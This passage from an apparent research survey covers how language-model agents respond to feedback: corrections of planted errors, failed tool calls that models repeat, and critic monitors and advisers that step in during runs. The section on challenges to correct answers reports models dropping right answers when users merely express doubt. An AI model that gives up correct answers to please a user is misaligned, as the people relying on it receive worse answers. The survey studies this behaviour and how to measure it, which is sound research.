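The real conversations have no answer key, so the researchers also took 500 good replies by o3 and made four faulty versions of each. One kind of error reversed cause and effect, and another left out an essential detail. For example, a database command meant to delete inactive users might omit that condition and delete all users.

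| Issues resolved (percent) | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 89 |
| Real conversations, Qwen3 8B | 26 | 53 |
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3 | 95.6 |
| Planted errors, Qwen3 8B | 42.7 | 77.9 |

Gemini, the larger model, used feedback at least as well as Qwen. In the real conversations, feedback reduced the number of unresolved issues by 63 percent for Gemini and 36 percent for Qwen. With planted errors, the reductions were 68 and 61 percent. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that smaller models benefit far more from feedback. Smaller models do gain more in percentage points, but they also have more issues left to fix.

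The results with planted errors are more trustworthy than those from real conversations. With planted errors, the judge had a description of the correct repair, and it agreed well with human annotators (a kappa of 0.81). In the real conversations, the agreement was weak (0.24), and the judge checked only whether the revision did what the user asked for, so a revision that followed a mistaken objection would have counted as a success.

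These gains don't contradict the plateau that Jiang and colleagues found. Even with the user's objection, Gemini left 11 percent of the issues in the real conversations unresolved and Qwen left 47 percent. The corrections were probably also easier to carry out, because telling a model that a command lacks a condition almost gives it the fix, while a hint about an AIME problem may leave most of the work to the solver.

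The same study found that a model comparing two revisions can overlook the benefit of feedback. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged Gemini 3 Flash's two revisions of a planted error, one made with feedback and one without. It saw the original question and both revisions, but not the feedback. It chose the revision made without feedback in 37.8 percent of cases and the one made with feedback in 27.2 percent, and called the rest ties. In 205 cases, only the revision made with feedback had repaired the error, but the judge chose it just 54.6 percent of the time. With Qwen's revisions, that figure was 80.9 percent. A harness that lets a model choose between an old and a new version could therefore discard a successful correction.

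### Measurements after a failed movement

A simulator can measure exactly how far an action missed its target, so there is little doubt that its feedback is accurate. In *Inhabitant* (2026), Zhang, Liu and Xiao had agents direct a simulated person through 75 household tasks, such as returning a towel to the sofa or kicking a ball under a table. The agent specifies where the body, hands and feet should be at certain moments. A motion generator turns these positions into a movement, which the simulator carries out. The agent can then request measurements, such as the distance between a hand and a cup, and revise the movement before adding it to the final sequence. To grasp an object, the palm has to come within 10 cm of it.

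After a missed grasp, the agents differed widely in how often the next try succeeded:

| Percent | Next grasp succeeds, hand or pose target revised | Next grasp succeeds, target unchanged | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47 | 21 | 98.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 44 | – | 82.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27 | 24 | 93.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 24 | 9 | 44.0 |
| gpt-6-luna | 24 | 10 | 30.7 |

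All five models requested a measurement after at least 80 percent of their tries, so the weaker models did not fail for lack of information. A revision by Opus was about twice as likely to work as one by GLM or gpt-6-luna.

Sonnet doesn't fit a simple ranking by strength. Its revised targets succeeded only slightly more often than its unchanged ones, yet it completed more tasks than Gemini. It made 23.6 tries per task, compared with 12.5 for Gemini and 17.1 for Opus, and more tries can make up for imprecise corrections when failed tries carry no penalty. These success rates are only roughly comparable across models, because each model missed different grasps and may have changed something besides the target, such as where the person stood. Zhang and colleagues also ran each task only once.

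An agent also needs a way to act on what it learns. On a subset of 20 tasks, Opus completed 19 when it could set positions and poses, but four when it could only describe movements in words, although it had the same measurements. Knowing that the hand stopped a few centimetres short is little use if the agent can only reword its request.

Removing the measurements while keeping control over positions had a smaller effect. Opus still completed 17 of the 20 tasks, because it could see images of each try and learned from the simulator whether the task was complete. But it needed about 23 tries per task instead of 15, and the body bumped into things almost twice as often.

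### Challenges to correct answers

All the feedback discussed so far was meant to be right. In *Are You Sure?* (2023), Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues tested how models react when someone doubts their answer, whether or not it is correct. Their FlipFlop experiment had ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, answer questions from seven classification tasks, and then challenged their answers.

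Over 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46 percent of their answers, and their accuracy fell by an average of 17 percentage points. Accuracy fell by about 7 points when the user asked whether the model was absolutely certain. It fell by about 23 when the user said "I don't think so, are you sure?" or claimed that their teacher had called the answer wrong, although none of these messages contained evidence about the question.

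Every model changed wrong answers more often than right ones, so the challenges prompted some useful reconsideration. GPT-4 changed about 30 percent of its wrong answers and 10 percent of its right ones. It still lost 6.4 points, because 88 percent of its original answers were right. To break even at that accuracy, a model's recovery rate must be more than seven times its disruption rate. GPT-4's recovery rate could have been at most three times its disruption rate, even if every wrong answer it changed had become right.

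These models are long out of date, and Laban and colleagues were able to reduce the problem by fine-tuning Mistral 7B, a small open model, on artificial conversations of this kind. Its loss of accuracy shrank by 60 percent. But some newer models still change their answers in response to doubt, as GPT-5.2 sometimes did in the small test described in the previous section.

### Why resistance to false messages has to be measured too

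If an experiment contains only correct messages, an agent that accepts every message gets a perfect score. To find out whether an agent can judge messages, we need to measure how often it accepts false ones as well as true ones.

Suppose that agent A accepts 95 percent of correct messages and 90 percent of incorrect ones, while agent B accepts 75 percent of correct messages and only 10 percent of incorrect ones. A test with nothing but correct messages puts A 20 points ahead. If we count how often each agent makes the right decision, the order depends on the source of the messages:

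| Right decisions (percent) | 90% of messages correct | 80% correct | 60% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, accepts nearly everything | 86.5 | 78 | 61 |
| Agent B, more selective | 76.5 | 78 | 81 |

The range in this table is realistic. When Olausson and colleagues collected comments on faulty programs, about 91 percent of the programmers' comments had no obvious inaccuracy, compared with 60 percent of GPT-4's. If we take those percentages as the shares of correct messages, agent A would do better than agent B with the programmers' comments but worse with GPT-4's.

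This changes how we should read the results on feedback friction. That experiment used oracle labels, so changing an answer could never lower the solver's score, although it could in ordinary use. Jiang and colleagues also found that models' confident first answers were more often right, at least when they measured confidence by token probability. A model that is more reluctant to change confident answers would therefore keep many correct answers when it receives false objections, but in an experiment without false objections, this reluctance can only lower its score. A change that makes a model follow correct feedback more often may also make it more likely to accept false feedback, but the friction experiments didn't test this.

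### True and false corrections in pairs

Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Yield*, designed a test with true and false messages in the ALFWorld household simulation. Just before or after the agent's first move, a simulated person tells it where to find an object. Each true message is paired with a false one that uses the same wording but names another place within reach. The agent has not yet observed anything that would show which one is true. The test has 972 messages, a true and a false one for each of 162 starting situations in three styles of wording.

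Accepting every message gives 50 percent accuracy, as does rejecting every message. Accepting only the messages the agent can carry out is no better, because the agent can reach both places.

Cheng and colleagues propose a rule that chooses between accepting the message, rejecting it, checking the place and asking the person again. Let π be the probability that the message is true. The expected losses are then

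- (1 − π) × the cost of accepting a false message, if the agent accepts;
- π × the cost of rejecting a true message, if the agent rejects.

Checking carries a fixed penalty but settles the question, because ALFWorld lists everything in a place the agent inspects. The agent picks the option with the lowest expected penalty.

In one example, the person claims that a saltshaker is in cabinet 2. The agent has no evidence either way, so π is 0.5. Either error has a loss of 1, so accepting and rejecting both have an expected loss of 0.5. Asking has a loss of 0.25 and checking has a loss of 0.10, so the agent opens the cabinet. It finds a glass bottle and a plate but no saltshaker, and rejects the claim.

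The agent made the right decision every time by checking, which took about 1.2 extra actions per message. This follows from the design, since the lists are always complete and correct. In a further experiment, Cheng and colleagues estimated π from how often each kind of object had appeared in each kind of place in ALFWorld's training games, so that the agent could skip some checks. It made four errors in each of two sets of about 300 cases.

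Asking the person again is less reliable than looking, because the person may repeat the mistake. Cheng and colleagues simulated people who sometimes failed to answer or answered wrongly. A version of the rule that assumed these people were always right made the wrong decision in 7.6 percent of cases.

Fixed rules made all the decisions in these experiments and no language model took part, so the results show what a selective agent could do but not how current language agents behave. Cheng and colleagues cite another benchmark, SycoBench-600, that tests whether language models accept correct feedback and resist incorrect feedback, but they note that such benchmarks mostly score answers to static questions.

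False messages also did little harm in this environment. Every strategy completed every task, even the one that believed every message, because an agent sent to the wrong cabinet finds it empty and searches the next one. In one comparison, where people always answered follow-up questions correctly, checking or asking when worthwhile did not clearly save effort over believing every message.

An agent has more reason to check a message when accepting a false one would do more harm. With the values from the saltshaker example, an agent that considers a message 98 percent likely to be true should accept it without checking, because the expected loss from accepting it is 0.02 and the loss from checking is 0.10. If accepting a false message were ten times as harmful, the expected loss would rise to 0.20, and the agent should check first.

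## How a recorded failure affects the next action

The most common feedback in an agent's context is an error message. When a tool call fails, the harness usually adds both the call and the message to the context so that the agent will try something else. But language models tend to repeat recent text in their context, which now includes the exact text of the failed call. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured these two effects separately in six small models and found that the record of a failure made the models more likely to repeat the failed call.

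### Corrective gain

The six models come from four families (SmolLM2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2) and have between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. The results may not apply to most commercial agents, which use far larger models.

The main test simulates an office with twelve tools for files, contacts, calendars and messages. Gumaan took correct calls, such as `find_contact(name='Dana Bergmann')`, and introduced one error into each, for example by changing the tool's name to `find_contacts`. Gumaan wrote these calls into the transcript instead of letting the models choose their own, so that every model faced the same mistakes.

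Let C be the context before the attempt, a the failing action and o the error message. The corrective gain is

G = log P(a | C) − log P(a | C + a + o)

G is the model's log-probability of writing the failing action, measured before the attempt, minus the same log-probability measured after the harness has recorded the failure. If the record works as intended, the action becomes less likely and G is positive. The logarithm is natural, so G is in nats. An increase of one nat in log-probability multiplies the probability by e, about 2.72.

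G was negative for all six models, averaging −17.38 nats per call, or −1.03 nats per token. On average, each token of the failed call became about 2.8 times as likely (Gumaan refers to odds, but for unlikely tokens the change in odds is nearly the same as the change in probability). For a 17-token call, that makes the whole call about 35 million times as likely. This increase is less dramatic than it looks, because the models would almost never have written these calls beforehand.

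Two other measures are easier to interpret. Gumaan compared the failed call with the correct one and two other wrong ones, and the failed call's share of their combined probability rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it. Under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely token, the models would have made exactly the failed call in 19 percent of cases after the failure and in none before it. This average comes almost entirely from the three SmolLM2 models, whose rates were 27 to 43 percent. The rate was 3 percent for Qwen2.5 and zero for Qwen3 and Llama. Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Llama also had clearly negative corrective gains, because a call can become much more likely without becoming the most likely one.

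### Separating the call from the error message

To find out which part of the record causes the effect, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral observation, n, which acknowledged the call without revealing whether it had worked ("Call recorded."). This splits the change into two parts:

- effect of the call's text = log P(a | C + a + n) − log P(a | C)
- effect of the error message = log P(a | C + a + o) − log P(a | C + a + n)

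When we add the two, the term with the neutral observation cancels, so the sum is −G. For the smallest model, the text of the failed call added 21.69 nats and the error message added 2.23, for a total of 23.92. Across the six models, the call's text accounted for 83 percent of the effect.

The error messages slightly increased repetition too, perhaps because they often name the tool and the argument again. Gumaan also tried a message that falsely reported success. Three of the six models were more likely to repeat the call after the true failure message than after the false success message, one was less likely to, and two showed no clear difference.

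In a second test, three of the models read faulty Python programs followed by the interpreter's real output. The gain was again about −1 nat per token. This time the error messages made the models slightly less likely to write the same program again, but the effect was far too small to offset that of reading the program. For the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2, the error message lowered the program's log-probability by 0.67 nats, while the program's text raised it by 71.

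Changing the message had little effect. Shortening it to a bare category or adding a hint that named the right argument made no measurable difference. Quoting the failed call again inside the message made repetition 0.71 nats more likely, and a second identical failure added 3.33 nats. The correct call also became more likely because it shares most of its tokens with the failed call, but the failed call gained about 13 nats more than the correct one did.

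### Remedies in the harness

If the text of the call does the damage, a harness could leave it out or prevent the model from writing it again. Gumaan compared these two approaches with an instruction and a restart:

- The harness replaces the failed call with a short description of the error, such as "an argument name was not recognised". This removed 76 percent of the effect. A bare "attempt 1 failed" did at least as well, so the benefit came from omitting the call rather than from the description.
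- The harness blocks the failed call during generation. Whenever the model has written all but the last token of the call, the harness sets the probability of that token to zero. It doesn't block the first token, because the correct call often begins the same way.
- The system prompt tells the model not to repeat a failed call. This left the probability of repetition almost unchanged.
- The harness deletes the failed call and its error message, and the model chooses again from a clean context.

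Gumaan then let Qwen2.5 0.5B work freely on 24 office tasks with greedy decoding and up to six steps per task:

| Percent | Failed actions that repeat an earlier failure | Runs that end in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard record | 31 | 29 | 42 |
| Instruction not to repeat | 24 | 17 | 58 |
| Description without the call | 16 | 8 | 33 |
| Failed call blocked | 8 | 12 | 42 |
| Description and blocking | 7 | 4 | 33 |
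| Clean context | 80 | 67 | 33 |

The clean context did worst because it gives the model exactly the same input as before the failed call, and greedy decoding produces the same output from the same input. Sampling could produce a different output, which is why plain retries often succeed. Corrective gain can't reveal this problem because it uses the clean context as its baseline.

Less repetition did not lead to more solved tasks. In one task, the agent had to save the result of a unit conversion and made the same faulty call five times. When that call was blocked, it kept the faulty part and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. The instruction was the only remedy that increased the number of solved tasks, from 10 to 14, although it did not clearly reduce repetition. Gumaan has no explanation for this, and the test was small, with one model and 24 tasks.

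### Mistakes the model was likely to make

A follow-up, *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (Gumaan, 2026), changes how we should read these results. It tested eight models of up to 1.7 billion parameters on Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes), Connect Four and Othello. When Gumaan constructed the failed moves, the average gain was again negative, at −1.38 nats per token, though only four models showed a clear effect and Llama 3.2 1B showed the opposite. But when the failed move was among the model's own top three choices, the gain was +1.34, so the record made repetition less likely.

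The direction depends on how likely the move was before the attempt:

| Percent of moves that greedy decoding would choose | Before the attempt | After the standard record | After a description without the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves with a probability below 1% | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| Moves with a probability above 30% | 91 | 38 | 60 |

Writing a move into the context seems to pull its probability towards a middle level, whatever it was before. A move that was one nat per token more likely than another before the attempt was only 0.18 nats more likely once the record was in the context. When a description that left out the move was used instead, the difference was 0.75 nats.

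An agent's own failures are mostly actions it was likely to take, so they resemble the second row. The standard record reduces repeats of these failures more than the description that looked so effective in the first study does, but many repeats remain. The constructed calls in the office test resemble the first row, because no model would have chosen them under greedy decoding. Results from these calls apply more to mistakes that someone else put into the transcript, or to an unlikely slip by a model that samples its actions. Gumaan didn't repeat this analysis with tool calls.

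When two of the models played freely with the standard record, 72 percent of failed moves repeated an earlier failed move. The share was 75 percent with the description and 94 percent with a clean context. Blocking nearly eliminated exact repeats, but the share of illegal moves fell only from 81 to 79 percent because the models mostly chose other illegal moves.

The tendency seems to come from the original training on text. Gumaan tested OLMo 2 1B at successive stages of its training, and the gain was already −0.52 nats per token before the model had learned to follow instructions. Most of the effect disappeared when the developers trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but this is only one model, so the result may not hold generally.

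### Yang's model of contaminated retries

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, looks at whole attempts instead of single actions. In the paper's Context-Contaminated Restart Model, a task consists of T tool calls that all have to succeed. Each call fails with probability ε₀ on the first attempt. Once a failed attempt is in the context, each call fails with a higher probability, ε₁. The first attempt therefore succeeds with probability p₀ = (1 − ε₀)^T and every retry with probability p₁ = (1 − ε₁)^T. The chance of success within K attempts is

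1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1)

Yang applied this model to published results for Verdent, a coding agent that solved 76.1 percent of the software-repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified in one attempt and 81.2 percent within three. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, Verdent would have solved 98.6 percent within three attempts, 17.4 points more than it did. To match the actual result, the chance that a retry succeeds (p₁) must be 0.113. Assuming eight calls per task, the error rate per call is then 0.034 on the first attempt (ε₀) and 0.239 on retries (ε₁), or 7.1 times as high.

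The match is not evidence of contamination, because Yang chose one free parameter to reproduce one number. Differences in task difficulty would explain the scores equally well. An agent that always solves 73 percent of the tasks and has an 11 percent chance per attempt on each of the others would get both of Verdent's scores without contamination. Assuming equal, independent chances also overestimates, by 35 and 37 points, the scores of two agents that started every retry afresh. Yang attributes those gaps to task difficulty but doesn't apply the same explanation to Verdent.

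Yang recommends always clearing the context before a retry. The model assumes that a failed attempt in the context always raises the error rate, so clearing it helps by assumption. Gumaan rejects this advice for agents that use greedy decoding, and recommends blocking the failed call and changing the context without quoting that call.

The two remedies also apply to different situations. Yang restarts the whole task, while Gumaan deletes one failed step and keeps the successful steps before it. A clean retry is still reasonable for an agent that samples its actions and can safely start over. If the agent's choices hardly vary, its context has to change, as it did when Bai and colleagues' ALFWorld agent could see its reflections.

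In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, Jain and Vedam (2026) tested agents on 19 issues from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. After certain failures, they discarded the conversation, kept the agent's edits and gave it a summary of the current state. This fresh context changed how runs failed but not how many succeeded. They also estimated the effect of restarting unfinished runs from scratch after 16 of 30 calls. One model appeared to gain 2.3 points, all from a single failed run. Another would have lost 42 points because its unfinished runs were more likely to succeed if they continued.

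### Size and larger models

In the office test, the effect shrank with size within SmolLM2, the only family with several models. The gain was −1.21 nats per token at 135 million parameters, −0.93 at 360 million and −0.71 at 1.7 billion. The larger models copied less, but they did not respond better to the error message. A line through all six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters. Gumaan warns against relying on this estimate, because leaving out one model at a time moves it anywhere from 20 to 79 billion. The trend was not consistent in the games, where SmolLM2 again improved with size but the estimate for Qwen2.5 was worse at 1.5 billion parameters than at 0.5 billion.

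Nobody seems to have measured corrective gain in a large model yet, and Gumaan's planned test at 7 billion parameters did not fit on the available hardware. Related experiments show that mistakes in the context affect large models too. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 models hard problems along with a failed solution by another model or an earlier run, and told them to check it before writing their own. Averaged over four sets of competition maths problems, accuracy changed as follows:

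| Percent correct | No draft | One failed draft |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.0 | 83.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7 | 17.5 |
| Nemotron-32B | 76.1 | 61.6 |
| Nemotron-7B | 61.9 | 48.9 |

GPT-5 lost only three points, but model size alone doesn't explain this smaller loss, since the larger Nemotron model lost as much as the smaller one. On most benchmarks, labelling the draft as wrong and warning against copying it did not restore accuracy. In the Game of 24, solutions written with the faulty draft in context were also closer to its structure than solutions written without it. Wrong answers left in the context may therefore be one reason the models that Jiang and colleagues tested did not fully use correct feedback.

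Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, tested a situation closer to Gumaan's neutral observation. The conversation already contained a wrong answer, given by the model or suggested by the user, and nobody pointed out the error. They report that performance fell by 38 percent on maths problems and 40 percent on coding problems with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models made more mistakes on long tasks when their history contained more errors. Larger models were no less affected unless they reasoned before answering.

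These experiments measured answers, not tool calls, but agents with larger models also repeat calls. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash often repeated a call with the same arguments after it had failed or returned nothing. On two question-answering benchmarks, the agent repeated at least one call in 30 to 45 percent of tasks when it chose one step at a time, and in 2 to 6 percent when it planned its calls in advance. The experiment didn't test the agent with failed calls removed from its context, so we can't tell whether the record caused the repetition or simply didn't prevent it.

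## Guidance messages sent during a run

An error message covers only the agent's last action. A guidance message can add something missing from the record of the run, such as a diagnosis or a better next step, while the agent can still change course. It can also interrupt a run that was going well. In experiments from 2026, such messages lowered one agent's score by more than 30 percentage points and raised another's by 15.

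### Four experiments

Vasudev and colleagues sent agents a fixed warning whenever a critic model predicted failure. In *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model advise agents that repair software. In *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) told an agent to change its method while it was training a small language model. In *AgentTether*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reminded customer-service agents of a diagnosis from an earlier failed attempt.

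| Study | Who writes the message | What triggers it | What it contains | What it is compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasudev and colleagues | Nobody, the text is fixed | A small model predicts failure | A request to reconsider | Complete runs without the critic |
| Liu and colleagues | A stronger model, or a fixed text | Rules detect loops, skipped work or stagnation | Advice on the next step | Complete runs without advice |
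| Lim and colleagues | The researchers | The researchers pick a point in a finished run | An instruction to use a named method | What the agent originally did from that point |
| Zhao and colleagues | The harness, with help from a model | Checks detect repetition or a departure from the diagnosis | A reminder of the correction | Retries with the diagnosis only at the start |

Three of the studies compare complete runs of the same tasks, but these runs often diverge before the first message arrives. Forking a run avoids this problem by continuing it from one saved point in several ways, as Canale and Soulis do in their replays. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) also forks runs, and shows that messages rescued some and spoiled others.

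*TraceGraph* (2026) describes a good way to test guidance messages in coding agents. When a detector finds that a run is in trouble, the harness continues it once unchanged, once at a higher temperature and once with a note about the likely problem. The higher-temperature branch shows whether the agent needed the note or only needed to try something different.

### A general warning

Vasudev and colleagues used a critic model with 0.6 billion parameters. They trained it on 7,636 steps from agent runs, each labelled with whether the run eventually succeeded. On new tasks it reached an AUROC of 0.94, which means it gives a step from a failing run a higher risk than a step from a successful run 94 percent of the time.

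When the critic predicted a probability of failure above 60 percent, the harness intervened, at most three times per task. In one version, it let the agent's action go ahead and added a message that the critic "predicts this action may lead to task failure" and that the agent should reconsider. In another, it undid the action and had the agent try again. Each version used either the critic's raw probabilities or probabilities calibrated to match how often runs actually failed.

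The three benchmarks were HotPotQA (100 questions), GAIA (30 tasks for a general assistant) and ALFWorld (202 household tasks):

| Percent of tasks solved | Without critic | With warning (calibrated) | Best of the four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, Qwen3 8B | 57.0 | 49.7 | 54.7 |
| HotPotQA, GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 66.7 | 70.3 |
| HotPotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 36.7 | 38.0 |
| GAIA, Qwen3 8B | 18.9 | 10.0 | 14.5 |
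| GAIA, GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 31.1 | 31.1 |
| GAIA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 14.4 | 16.7 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3 8B | 5.8 | 7.8 | 8.6 |
| ALFWorld, GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 13.4 | 15.8 |
| ALFWorld, MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 16.5 | 16.6 |

No version improved any agent's score on HotPotQA or GAIA. On ALFWorld, where the agents failed at least five tasks in six, the best version gained between 0.5 and 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain was statistically significant, but it is the best result from four versions, and Vasudev and colleagues treat it only as evidence of the direction of the effect.

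The harm on HotPotQA and GAIA came entirely from interventions in the first two steps, on tasks that the agent would otherwise have solved almost immediately. Qwen had the correct Cantonese slang term for Westerners, "gweilo", but after three interventions it answered in Chinese characters instead of English. It also had the correct answer when asked which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, but the critic objected, so it started a search. The critic objected to the search too, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. The share of HotPotQA runs in which MiniMax gave no answer rose from 3 to 46 percent.

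A critic with a high AUROC can still raise frequent false alarms, because AUROC measures only how well it ranks steps. In one set of runs on HotPotQA, Qwen solved 58 of 100 questions without the critic, yet the critic intervened at least three times on 78 of the same 100. It therefore intervened at least three times on at least 36 questions that the agent could answer without it. The paper's title contrasts accurate prediction with failed prevention, but the predictions were probably much less accurate in live use than on recorded steps. One reason is that an intervention changes the run, which can trigger another intervention.

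However, choosing better when to intervene would not have helped much. Vasudev and colleagues calculated the possible gains from an oracle critic that intervened only on runs that were going to fail. On HotPotQA, the version that undoes actions would have gained 7.7 points with Qwen, 4.7 with GLM and 4.0 with MiniMax. Picking the better of two complete runs would have gained 11.0, 6.7 and 11.0 points, respectively.

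The second set of numbers controls for the effect of retrying. Both calculations count a task as solved if either of two runs solved it, and the two complete runs were presumably both without the critic. If so, a plain second run solved more previously failed tasks than a run with interventions did. The interventions seem to have lowered the chance of success even on those tasks.

### Recovery and disruption rates for the warning

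The recovery and disruption rates given earlier for these agents come from the following counts across HotPotQA and GAIA:

| | Failures rescued | Successes spoiled | Break-even failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 58 of 234 (25%) | 13 of 89 (15%) | 37% |
| Qwen3 8B | 66 of 387 (17%) | 31 of 142 (22%) | 56% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 61 of 512 (12%) | 62 of 178 (35%) | 75% |

The counts do not match the scores. GLM solved about 70 HotPotQA questions in each of three runs without the critic, but the counts include only 89 of its successes. GLM and Qwen both failed on GAIA more often than their break-even rates, so at the rates in the table, GLM should have gained about 11 points there and Qwen about 10. Instead, every version of the intervention lowered their scores. The break-even condition always holds for rates measured on the same tasks, so the rates on GAIA must have been very different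 from those in the table.

The paper advises running a pilot on about 50 tasks, estimating the recovery and disruption rates, and using the intervention only if the failure rate is above the threshold. The pilot has to use the same kind of task that the agent will face later, and it may need more than 50 tasks. In the ALFWorld pilot, Qwen's estimated recovery rate was 12 percent and its disruption rate 56 percent, which gave a threshold of 82 percent, below the actual failure rate of 89 percent. The prediction of a gain was correct, but the agent solved only about five of the 50 tasks per run, so the disruption rate was estimated from very few successes.

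### Advice on the next step

Liu and colleagues separate deciding whether to send a message from writing it. They argue that a model asked to find a problem and suggest a correction tends to find a problem even when there is none. In their system, LivePlan, an ordinary program checks each proposed action for ten kinds of problem, including looping, editing code before locating the bug, submitting a repair without testing it, and spending more than seven steps in a row on one phase of the work.

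If the program finds a problem, a stronger model reads the task, the recent steps and the previous advice, then writes one recommendation for the next step, at most once every five steps. In between, the harness sends a fixed message for that type of problem. The message for a loop includes the repeated action and a request to explain how it helps or choose a better one. In more serious cases, such as submitting without testing, the harness also blocks the action, up to five times in a row.

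The tests used two sets of software-repair tasks, SWE-bench Verified and the Python part of the harder SWE-bench Pro. GPT-5.2-Codex wrote guidance for DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and MiniMax-M3 wrote guidance for its predecessor, M2.5.

| Percent of tasks solved | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, no advice | 38.2 | 37.8 | 74.2 |
| Verified, LivePlan | 49.4 | 48.4 | 79.2 |
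| Pro, no advice | 21.8 | 13.2 | 52.5 |
| Pro, fixed messages only | 25.0 | 18.9 | 54.2 |
| Pro, advice every five steps | 28.8 | 26.1 | 54.5 |
| Pro, LivePlan | 34.1 | 28.4 | 58.0 |

LivePlan gained about 10 points on average. Unlike the critic's warnings, its messages also helped an agent that mostly succeeded. In the SWE-bench Verified runs that received messages, MiniMax solved 28 tasks that it had failed without advice and failed seven that it had solved. Without advice it solved 371 of the 500 tasks, so the recovery rate was about 22 percent and the disruption rate about 2 percent. At that success rate, a recovery rate three times the disruption rate would have been enough to break even.

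MiniMax gained fewer points than the two weaker agents, but it had fewer failures left to correct. On SWE-bench Verified, the gain was 17 to 19 percent of each agent's original failures. On SWE-bench Pro, it was 11 percent for MiniMax and 16 to 18 percent for the others, so MiniMax may have benefited slightly less there.

Some of the improvement probably comes from the adviser's own ability to solve the task. The study does not report how many tasks the advisers would have solved alone, so we cannot tell how much better it is for a strong model to advise a weaker one than to do the work itself. The advice was cheap, at one to six cents per task.

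### Correct advice that the agent did not carry out

With LivePlan, 244 tasks went from unsolved to solved and 37 went from solved to unsolved, across both benchmarks and all three agents. Two of the researchers read these runs and compared the advice with the official repairs. They concluded that in nearly all of the 37 losses, the advice was correct and arrived in time, but the agent failed to carry it out.

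In one example, MiniMax was repairing a bug in Ansible, a program for managing servers. It had been reading code for a long time, so at step 14 the adviser told it to start editing and listed all five parts of the correct repair. The agent began to follow this advice, but later decided that one of the edits was wrong, reversed it at step 56 and submitted an incomplete repair. In a run without advice, it kept reading until step 24 and then wrote a complete repair.

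The agent didn't follow the advice to the end, but the advice may also have come too early. In the run without it, the agent spent ten more steps collecting information before it edited anything, and it may have needed that information to recognise that the edit was right. A correct list of changes doesn't help much if the agent can't tell why they are correct. A similar problem appeared in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, where solvers often failed even with hints from a model that had the answer.

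The successful example, also from Ansible, required less understanding. DeepSeek-V3 had written an incomplete repair and then spent seven steps writing test scripts that didn't work. The adviser told it to stop testing and look at the main logic again. The model did so and submitted a correct repair at step 33. In the run without advice, it kept working on the scripts and failed at step 55.

### Specific and general messages

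LivePlan's fixed messages raised scores on SWE-bench Pro by 1.7 to 5.8 points, while the full system raised them by 5.5 to 15.2. This suggests that specific advice works better than fixed messages, although the specific advice also came from a stronger model.

*RIPPLE* (2026), which presents a method for training coding agents to recover from mistakes, tests more directly how a message's content affects recovery. It forks runs at the same point, keeps the model, files, remaining budget and random seed the same, and varies only the critique the agent reads. It then measures how often the agent recovers within eight turns. A full critique, which contains evidence of a problem and a direction for correcting it, raised recovery by 23.1 percentage points over no critique, while a generic critique raised it by 2.2 points.

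A critique that pointed in the wrong direction lowered recovery by 14.2 points, and the share of tests that had passed before but now failed rose by 12.1 points. So the agent followed specific messages whether or not they were right. An agent trained to recover from mistakes may respond to critiques more strongly than an ordinary one, but wrong details also misled the agents Liu and colleagues tested. They compared LivePlan with SAGE, in which an adviser reads a finished run and writes a new plan for another attempt. One plan told the agent to change a file that did not exist. The agent spent its first ten steps looking for it, then gave up on a task it had solved without the plan. SAGE lowered the scores of DeepSeek-V3 and MiniMax by two to three points but raised Gemini's by five.

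Vasudev and colleagues also tried a longer message in place of their fixed warning. Qwen's score on HotPotQA rose from 49.7 to 54.0 percent, still below the 57.0 percent it scored without the critic, while MiniMax's fell from 36.7 to 24.7 percent. They describe the new message as an explanation based on the task and the agent's actions, but the template in the paper's appendix only gives the probability of failure and asks the agent to stop, think more carefully and try something else. The result is therefore weaker evidence that specific advice fails than that a more forceful warning can do more damage.

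### Telling an agent to change its method

Lim and colleagues studied an agent that had ten hours to train a small language model to do well on a benchmark. Agents given this job can run the training and fix errors in it, but they rarely change the basic method. Across 1,338 recorded runs, several agents changed it in only 2.1 percent of the steps from one training attempt to the next. They usually used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers. When scores stopped rising, they mostly adjusted the examples or the settings.

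The researchers tested whether a message could change this, using three finished runs by Claude Code with Opus 4.6, one each for GSM8K, HumanEval and AIME 2025. They started two new branches from a point in the middle of each run. In one, they told the agent to switch to a method based on reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers that pass a check. In the other, they asked it to reconsider its current strategy, without naming an alternative. Both branches had as much time left as the original run had at that point.

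| Final score of the trained model | Original run | Asked to reconsider | Told to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (% correct) | 47.8 | 48.0 | 65.2 |
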